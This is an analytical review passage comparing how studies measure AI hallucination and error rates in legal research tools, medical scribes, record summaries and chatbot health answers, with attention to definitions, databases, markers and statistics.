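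Magesh and colleagues also acknowledge that they made the questions difficult on purpose, so the 17–33% is not an estimate of how often the tools fail in everyday practice. The test was more than adequate for their aim, which was to check the vendors' claims that search had all but eliminated hallucinations. Given the margin of error with 202 questions, the true hallucination rate on questions like these is roughly 12–23% for Lexis+ AI and 27–40% for Westlaw, so the gap between the two tools is unlikely to be chance.

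### Counting only cases that do not exist

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues used a much narrower definition of hallucination to test whether newer models invent fewer cases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had caught invented citations, and the models produced more than 8,000 citations in total.

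The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues calculate that a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would arise by chance about once in 1,000 times. That probability may be too low, because they compared GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. The experiment is still good evidence against assuming that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last. In the Japanese bar exam test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also made more errors than the older GPT-4o, getting 22.8% of its legal references wrong compared with 10.2% under the prompt that worked best.

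The definition excludes invented quotations and misgrounding, so every authority that troubled the court in *Farris* would have counted as correct. Liu and colleagues therefore call their rates a conservative lower bound. GPT-4o's rate of 1.23% does not mean that the other 98.77% of its citations supported the arguments for which they were cited.

Newer models' citations are also harder to check. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, and a lawyer may recognise such a case at once. The median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. Less famous cases can support a better-tailored argument, but they are more likely to be missing from free databases, and some carry reference numbers that only Westlaw uses. A tenant without a Westlaw subscription may therefore have no practical way to tell an obscure case from an invented one. Newer models also put more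 citations into each document, so checking can take longer even when the error rate falls.

### Choosing what to check against

Liu and colleagues looked up the citations in both Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions. Using two sources was wise because a missing case may be invented, or the database may be incomplete. In a later test by the same researchers, citation-checking software often flagged real cases as false when CourtListener did not have them.

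*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how far an incomplete database can distort a result. Ovcharov, who works for LEX AI, a legal AI firm in Kyiv, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral's Pixtral Large, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite), which gave 400 responses in total. Software then extracted every reference to an article of a legal code and looked it up in a database of the articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. A reference counted as real if the article was in the database and as hallucinated if it was not.

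In May 2026 the database held about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 court decisions. Checked against those records, between 15% and 21% of the citations in the AI responses seemed to be hallucinated, depending on the model. Ten weeks later, after a routine update, the database held 331 million records from 58 million decisions. When Ovcharov rescored the same 400 responses with the same software, the rates fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from first place to third, though the differences between models were too small to be reliable in either round.

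The update had also changed which types of law the database covered. To find out whether size alone explained the drop, Ovcharov simulated smaller databases by keeping only a random share of the large one's records. If each record survives with probability p, an article that courts have cited k times will still appear in the database with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

The small database had about one record for every 700 in the large one. At that ratio, an article cited 1,000 times in the large database has a 76% chance of appearing in the small one, and one cited 100 times has a 13% chance. The simulation reproduced the original scores to within about two percentage points on average. The models had lost points for citing law that courts mention less often.

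Ovcharov also used a separate register of legislation to check 54 citations that the small database had rejected. All 54 were real articles. They came from a fifth system, the firm's own product LEX Chat, and not from the 400 responses, so they do not establish whether the rejected citations from the other four models were also real. The large database provides more direct evidence because it contained almost everything those models had cited. It rejected only four different articles. Two were clearly invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. One was real, and the fourth may have been repealed.

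The lower figure is more accurate for invented articles, but like the narrow definition in the ChatGPT experiment, it doesn't count citations to real articles that have nothing to do with the question. Ovcharov accepts this and argues that such errors matter more in practice than invented article numbers. Missing records may also be a bigger problem in countries like the United States and England, where lawyers rely heavily on past cases, because case databases tend to have more gaps than statute databases.

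Ovcharov had a commercial interest in LEX Chat, his own product, which the first version of the paper ranked top. The new version withdraws that comparison because LEX Chat searches the same court decisions that supplied the database. The correction is easier to believe because it removes his own product from first place. However, nobody can repeat the first round, since the update overwrote the small database.

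### Choosing who marks the answers

Magesh and colleagues marked every answer by hand. To test their marking instructions, they gave 48 answers to another marker who had not seen the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 85.4% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. That is good for legal work, where reasonable people disagree about what a case decided. But if markers differ on one answer in seven, a gap of two or three percentage points between products could come from the marking.

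Dahl and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of answers to check, too many to mark by hand. For five of their tasks, such as stating what a case decided, they also had no list of correct answers. For these tasks, they asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. This method misses any error that a model makes both times, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For statements of what a case decided, that minimum was 63%.

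The true rate was probably much higher. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers against Westlaw and could confirm only 42 as correct, which would put the error rate at 86%. The 300 may not be representative, but a model that repeated the same wrong answer clearly scored well under the original method.

Fan and colleagues used a model to mark answers. Their software extracts individual claims from an answer, searches the web for the source each one cites, reads the full text where it can, and decides whether the source supports the claim. They compared its decisions with those of two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and the software matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. That is close to human performance, but the claims came from answers about academic research. The software could do worse on law, where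 many sources require a subscription.

### Answers, claims or citations

Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues. In the newer test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% on legal questions, and Westlaw's tool had a rate of 33% in 2024. The matching rates do not necessarily mean that nothing had changed in a year and a half.

Westlaw's figure is the share of answers with at least one hallucination, while the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is the share of individual claims that were hallucinated. Fan and colleagues checked up to five claims per answer. If 33% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, 86% of answers with five claims would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that percentage, but it would still be far above Westlaw's 33%.

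A leading model from late 2025 is unlikely to be that much worse than a product apparently built on GPT-4. The newer test was stricter. It required a citation for each factual claim, and a claim failed if the source did not support its details, even if the statement of law was correct. Each conversation also included two follow-up questions, and models sometimes repeated a false reference from an earlier answer. The models searched the open web rather than a legal database. Any of these differences could raise the rate, so the comparison cannot show whether the technology has improved.

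The choice of unit can also change how products rank within one test. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so counting errors per claim would probably have narrowed the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. But a lawyer who has to check the whole answer has more to read when it is longer, so the error rate per answer is not unfair to Westlaw.

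### Newer models and current products

Because Fan and colleagues tested many models in the same way, their results are useful for comparing those models with each other. These are the rates for legal questions at each model's default settings:

| Model | Claims hallucinated without web search | Claims hallucinated with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | not tested |
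| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |

Among OpenAI's models, the newer one did better than the older one, and reasoning before answering helped, though more reasoning did not always help further. GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at the low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across settings. Fan and colleagues note that models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which creates more opportunities for error.

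Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 84.0% to 29.6% on questions about academic research, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions with web search than without it. Across the whole test, models misdescribed real sources far more often than they cited sources that didn't exist.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. Public legal tests tend to appear months after the models they cover, so a firm buying software in December 2026 is unlikely to find a comparable error rate for the model inside it. The tests also lag behind how people use AI. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) points out that earlier legal tests grade single answers, whereas newer systems work as agents that search, take notes and draft over many steps. An agent can misstate at step ten something it found correctly at step two, and a test of single answers would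 not detect that error.

Vals AI, an American testing company, publishes the reports that come closest to a regular public test of legal products. For its *VLAIR* report, it put 200 questions on US law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers in July 2025. According to LLRX, the legal products answered 78–81% of the questions accurately, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 69%. An answer counted as accurate only if it answered the question correctly and contained no incorrect statements. About one AI answer in five failed, though not necessarily because of hallucination, since an answer can also fail by missing the point. ChatGPT had web search, which may explain why it did about as well as the specialist products.

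Vals AI also publishes an overall score. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) explains that accuracy makes up 50% of it, the quality of the sources 40%, and presentation 10%. In principle, a wrong answer with excellent sources and a tidy layout could earn half the marks, so buyers should not rely on the overall score alone.

The larger weakness is that all the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. vLex agreed to enter its product Vincent AI but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for tools made for large organisations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published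 results will tend to make the industry look better than it is. Magesh and colleagues avoided this problem by not letting vendors choose whether their results appeared.

These tests measure what the software produces, but a court sees what a lawyer files with its help. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues measured work done with AI more directly in a randomised trial of 127 law students, which LLRX describes. Students who used Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, handed in work with roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without a legal database produced better analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Both groups worked much faster than the students without AI. The trial used tools from late 2024. Students may also check their work less carefully than a lawyer who has to sign the brief, or more carefully than a lawyer who is short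 of time.

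## Measuring errors in AI-written medical notes

Published error rates for AI-written medical notes vary as widely as the legal ones. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI medical summaries, mentions hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches the rate Asgari and colleagues found in notes written by GPT-4.

### From conversation to note

An AI scribe usually works in two stages. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model then rewrites the transcript as a note with headings such as history, examination and plan.

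Errors can enter at either stage. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes. A prescribed skin cream called Cetraben became cetirizine, an allergy tablet, which looks like a mishearing. The second stage can change the meaning of words that the software heard correctly. One clinician planned to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing), but the note recorded it as done. The model may also fill a gap with a guess. One patient's name was inaudible, and it appeared in the note as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Other errors are omissions. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis.

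Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed safety feedback from clinicians who used AI scribes in a large American hospital system, and concluded that transcription errors may put patients at risk. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles, which found that scribes can also miss facial expressions and gestures. Bradley Menz and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, found that adding video to simulated medication histories removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

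A record summariser selects notes from the patient's file and has a model condense them. It can overlook or misreport an important note, though it cannot mishear speech because it works from text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians gave feedback on 208 summaries and rated 75 of them negatively. Their complaints included missing and erroneous information. Some omissions arose because the tool could process only a limited amount of text.

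### GPT-4's notes, sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues did the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written notes. They tested 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps on 25 mock consultations each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, checking the note for hallucinations and the transcript for omissions. They graded an error as major if it could change the patient's care.

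| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Counted per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are measured against the sentences in the transcript and hallucinations against those in the note, and a transcript has almost four times as many sentences as a note.

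Asgari and colleagues found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, because omissions were much more common overall. A clinic that tracked only hallucinations would therefore miss most of the serious errors. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm because a much larger share of them were major, which is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission.

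The notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 = 35%

A 10-sentence note would have a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a 60-sentence note would have a 59% chance. Major hallucinations affected 0.65% of sentences, which works out to about 17% of 29-sentence notes.

These estimates are rough because the errors were not spread evenly. One configuration, which the researchers abandoned, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. The 18 runs also included one in which clinicians wrote the notes and another in which GPT-4 revised a note that already contained errors. The 1.47% is therefore an average across experiments, not the error rate of any one system. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the study worked from transcripts, so the result doesn't include speech recognition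 errors.

### What changing the prompt did

The differences between configurations are more informative than the average. One revised prompt asked for precise wording, a clear statement of whether the patient had drug allergies, and the negative findings and "unknown" labels described earlier. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1.

The researchers also had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, which made the results much worse. Compared with the earlier prompt, which had the model write the note directly, major hallucinations rose from four to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. A third series of prompts produced notes in fixed fields that a records system could read. Over four versions, major omissions fell from 61 to none and hallucinations of all kinds from four to three.

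The fall from four major hallucinations to one is weak evidence of improvement, because five errors would split at least that unevenly between two equally good prompts more than a third of the time. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is far too large to be chance, but it may not carry over fully to new patients, because the researchers refined and scored the prompts on the same consultations. Even finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a major omission in as many as 11% of notes.

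Senior clinicians at Tortus AI, the scribe company that employed the researchers, settled disagreements between the doctors who marked the notes. The paper suggests that good prompts can bring AI error rates below human ones. That claim relies largely on an earlier study by Francesco Moramarco and colleagues, who counted an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their markers may well have been stricter or more lenient than the doctors in the newer paper. In the newer paper's own comparison, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions.

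### One note in three

In the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes, which the paper does not name, on 142 consultations: 57 recorded British appointments with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. The scribes produced 565 notes. Two of them received audio, while the third received transcripts and produced two notes for each consultation.

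AI models did nearly all the marking. Claude Opus 5 read each note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on the first 11 readings and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of these, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

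The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another 42 findings were examination results from remote consultations in which no examination took place. These resemble the invented "lungs clear", but here the transcript is enough to show the error, because a doctor cannot listen to a patient's chest over the telephone.

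Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. The test was arguably unfair here, since the scribes had no patient record and a clinic's system would often supply those details. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The three products' error rates ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. The scribe with the lowest rate was given transcripts instead of audio, and it may have done better partly because it could not make transcription errors. Fox and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the products.

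### How the marking changes the result

Fox and colleagues also tested the marking itself, which is more unusual. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared what different reviewers would have counted as errors. They gave a model a strict instruction, to reject a possible error if it could defend doing so, and a lenient one, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

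| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could therefore be reported as containing errors in one in four cases or in nearly all of them. Changing the instruction made the biggest difference, but changing the model while keeping the same strict instruction still doubled the share of notes found to contain an error.

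Doctors' verdicts suggest that the strict count is too low. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician with no other part in the study upheld 12 of 12. Between them they also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all of them genuine. This evidence is weak, because the two doctors accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw and may have tended to agree with whatever the software flagged. The lenient count is too high, because it includes faults that would make no difference to a patient. The share of notes with an error that a doctor would insist on correcting probably lies between the two.

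The authors work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers worry about how vendors measure errors. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the notes.

### The splint that nobody applied

In one of the American consultations, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica". The patient was to get a brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the splint anyway, and one note read "Thumb spica applied".

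A marker who only looked for the words in the transcript would pass this note, because the clinician did say "thumb spica". The error fits poorly into the usual categories, such as invention or mishearing, because the scribe recorded a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. Fox and colleagues could not place it in their scheme, which they had based on earlier studies of scribe errors.

The splint also shows how much an error rate depends on what a study counts. Several readings of the notes picked up the same mistake, so it appears as 11 of the 618 findings. Fox and colleagues estimate that these 11 represent about two distinct errors, and that all 618 represent about 265. Reporting the share of notes with an error avoids this double counting, but it treats a note with one finding the same as a note with 18, the most in the study.

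### Why omissions are harder to count

Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54–86% of the errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed. Differences between products explain some of that range. When Joshua Biro and colleagues had the same reviewers check two commercial scribes, omissions were 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's.

But the low share of omissions in the newer study comes mostly from how the models judged suspected errors. They confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by finding no support for it in the transcript, but confirming an omission requires deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note. That decision is nearly always open to doubt, and the models were instructed to reject doubtful cases.

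The models also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues re-examined. The rule is generous because a scribe might mention a penicillin allergy in the middle of the patient's history but leave the allergy section blank, and a doctor in a hurry may read only that section.

The studies' results are closer when compared by the share of notes containing errors instead of the number of errors. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. In a pilot that they cite, physicians who reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes reported accidental omissions in 18%. The methods were so different that this agreement may be a coincidence.

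### A summary tool inside hospital records

The best-known figure for record summaries, about 12%, comes from an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated a summary tool built into Epic's records software at a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. On average, it flagged about seven of the 60 units in each summary.

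The detector's possible errors make the 12% rate uncertain. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of 295 units, but these came from only five summaries. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all missed errors. Yesil Science goes too far in describing the flagged units as fabricated, because a hallucination can also be a real event with the wrong date.

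The tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. A long record contains many notes that have no bearing on the current stay, and a summariser should leave those out, although Yesil Science calls using so few notes cherry-picking. The more serious problem is that a hallucination rate covers only what the summary includes. A summary could omit the only note that recorded a bad reaction to an anaesthetic and still contain no hallucinations.

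The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool produced a second version, it had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the differences may be harmless changes of emphasis, but a colleague may read a different version from the one a doctor checked.

### What doctors notice in use

All these studies examined what the software wrote, whereas trials in working clinics mostly ask doctors what errors they noticed. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. Physicians in both scribe groups said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with an average score on a five-point scale of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UCLA Health's *UCLA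 study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns, and that the trial recorded one mild safety event.

"Occasionally" cannot be turned into an error rate. The scribe groups had 48,349 visits, about 300 per physician, so the word could mean three bad notes per physician or thirty. It also covers only the errors that physicians noticed. Wrong pronouns are easy to spot, which may be partly why they feature so prominently.

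A survey in another outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, instead measured the share of staff who had seen hallucinations. Of those who responded, 47% had seen them, including invented medicines, allergies and blood pressure readings. A fifth of that group, or about 9% of all respondents, said they occurred frequently. The 47% figure would tend to rise the longer staff used the scribe, even if the scribe's error rate stayed the same.

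### Why the figures do not form a ranking

The studies of GPT-4 in 2023 and of the products on sale in 2026 measured different things, so they do not show that GPT-4 was far more accurate, even though the headlines might suggest it.

| Study | Share of what? | Who marked it? | Omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in notes | Doctors with a transcript | Separate figure | 1.47% |
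| Fox and colleagues | Whole notes | AI models with a transcript | Included | 31.3% |
| Bodanki and colleagues | Small units of content | Automated detector | Not included | 11.79% |
| Lukac and colleagues | None, only ratings | Physicians who used the scribe | Included | "Occasionally" |

The severity thresholds also differ. The 1.47% figure includes trivial hallucinations, but Claude Opus 5 discarded more than half of the possible errors in the commercial scribes' notes as unimportant before the strict review began.

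The GPT-4 results alone could support four very different headlines. The figures below come from applying the same formula to the average note and transcript. Real errors cluster, so the true shares are probably lower.

| What counts as an error | Estimated share of GPT-4 notes affected |
|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 17% |
| All hallucinations | 35% |
| Major hallucinations and major omissions | 56% |
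| All hallucinations and omissions | 99% |

The 35% can't be compared directly with the 31.3% for commercial scribes, because the first figure leaves out omissions and the second leaves out most minor errors. Erin Palm and colleagues evaluated a scribe made by a company they all had ties to, giving each note a single yes-or-no rating for hallucinations. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. As the 20% shows, some of what a study counts as AI error would also turn up in a doctor's own notes, but Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison.

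Markers also disagree about inferences. If a patient takes metformin and the note lists diabetes, which nobody mentioned, one marker will call it a hallucination and another a sensible conclusion. Bhavik Vachhani and colleagues, who also work for a vendor, found that accepting reasonable clinical inferences cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. In the metformin example, the stricter rule is safer because the drug has other uses.

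### Benefits alongside the errors

The main argument for AI scribes is their effect on doctors. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, burnout scores improved by about 7% in both scribe groups compared with the group without one. Consultant360 describes a 24-week randomised trial with 66 practitioners in two American states, in which a scribe reduced work exhaustion and cut documentation time by about 22 minutes a day. Billing codes became more accurate, and the quality of the notes did not fall.

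UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), however, reports that AI notes scored lower than human notes on every measure, especially thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The study gave the same five standard cases to 11 scribes and 18 people. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since practitioners in a working clinic can correct a draft before they sign it.

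These benefits are modest, and clinics could easily lose them. Hughes, reporting on a pilot of AI-drafted hospital summaries, warns that employers may respond to the time saved by asking more of clinicians, which could cancel the improvement in burnout. Checking the drafts could also use up the time saved. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 22 minutes would lose nearly all of that by spending one extra minute per note checking for a missing allergy or an invented examination.

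## Measuring errors in AI medical answers

A reviewer can check an AI scribe's note against the recording of the visit. When someone asks a chatbot whether a sudden headache needs hospital care, the reviewer can only compare the reply with what doctors think a good answer would be. Researchers test such replies in three ways. Some ask a model ordinary medical questions, some plant a falsehood in the question, and some give the model to people and grade what those people decide. The error rates they report measure different things and range from zero to 100%.

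### Ordinary questions

In April 2026 *BMJ Open* published a study by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in which half of chatbots' health answers were "problematic". In February 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

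According to *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly steer a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. This definition covers more than hallucination. The experts also looked for false balance, so an answer that gave a stem-cell clinic's claims the same weight as clinical trials could be rated problematic even if every sentence in it was true.

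Tiller and colleagues modelled their questions on common searches and online myths, but also designed them to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation, so the questions were not a sample of what people ask. They accept that this may have overstated the problem. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, and nine came from closed questions, which often had a single right answer.

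According to the press release for the study, 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree. ScienceAlert is more likely to be right. If the press release were correct, the other four chatbots would have given only 20 highly problematic answers combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the five did not differ significantly overall.

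Rates were somewhat lower for questions that patients had actually asked. Draelos and colleagues had doctors review four chatbots' answers to such questions. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the doctors judged between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers problematic, and between 5% (Claude) and 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) unsafe.

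Researchers have mostly run small tests of newer models on single conditions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* put 11 questions about a wrist injury to each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. None was potentially harmful, though questions about a wrist injury offer few opportunities for a fatal error. All eight flawed answers came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. But a chatbot that gets 11 out of 11 answers right could still have a true error rate as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

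The rosacea study measured the share of references that the chatbots invented. This ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Advice can be sound even when the reference for it is invented, so these rates are weak evidence of whether following the advice would harm a patient.

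### Grading harm and counting what is missing

A chatbot that tells a patient with crushing chest pain to rest and drink water may have said nothing false, but it has left out the advice to get emergency care. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test that catches this kind of failure. They based its 100 cases on real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, changing the details to protect the patients. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale, from 1 (seriously harmful to do) to 9 (seriously harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

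In the latest version of the study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools did best. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which was worse than every model they tested. The adviser has a hallucination rate of zero, so a test that counted only false statements would have ranked it first.

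Not all the errors of commission were hallucinations either. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with preventive medicines and a slower drip. That was bad advice, but it didn't depend on an invented fact.

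The ratings describe potential harm, not injuries, and the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to have consulted a specialist, so the results do not show that the worst model endangers a quarter of patients. The marking was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might add unprompted. The ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the percentages. Even so, every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

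A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Its task was easier than most AI judges' because it only had to match each answer to a list that doctors had already rated. Judges without such a list can be much less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites work by Nasser in which different models giving absolute scores had an agreement of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect. The two statistics differ, but a buyer should still ask whether an AI judge worked from a doctors' checklist.

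OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, also relies on doctors' checklists. A group of 262 doctors wrote the criteria for adding or deducting points in its 5,000 conversations. At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 32%. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 46.2% on the 1,000 hardest conversations, compared with 31.6% for o3. OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

An answer on HealthBench can lose points for making a dangerous claim, failing to ask a question, or explaining something badly, and the total score doesn't separate these. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the answers were wrong. The scores are useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but they can't serve as inputs to the expected-loss formula.

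### Planting a falsehood

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease, and gave them to six models. A model failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real, and passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or left it alone (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025).

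At default settings the models failed in 50–83% of cases, with a mean of 66%. GPT-4o was the best of the six at 53%. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate cut the mean to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely word, made no significant difference. This suggests the failures were not just due to randomness in word choice, so asking the same question several times would probably not expose them.

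A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 accepted invented details more often than its predecessor did. It adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, and the warning reduced this to 7.67%. A hospital could easily add such a warning to every prompt, but it should first check how the warning affects answers to questions with no false details, because the model may also start to reject real test results. A test in which every case contains a falsehood is poorly suited to measuring that effect.

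As with the legal questions that contained a mistake, how often a typical user sees this error depends on how common such questions are. If, hypothetically, one question in 50 contained an invented detail, a model that accepted 66% of those details would make this error on 1.3% of all questions. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportion. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, classes the experiment as unlike real-world use because the misinformation was intentional. That is fair, though the researchers never presented it as a survey of normal use. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they recommend the method to hospitals, developers and regulators as a stress test.

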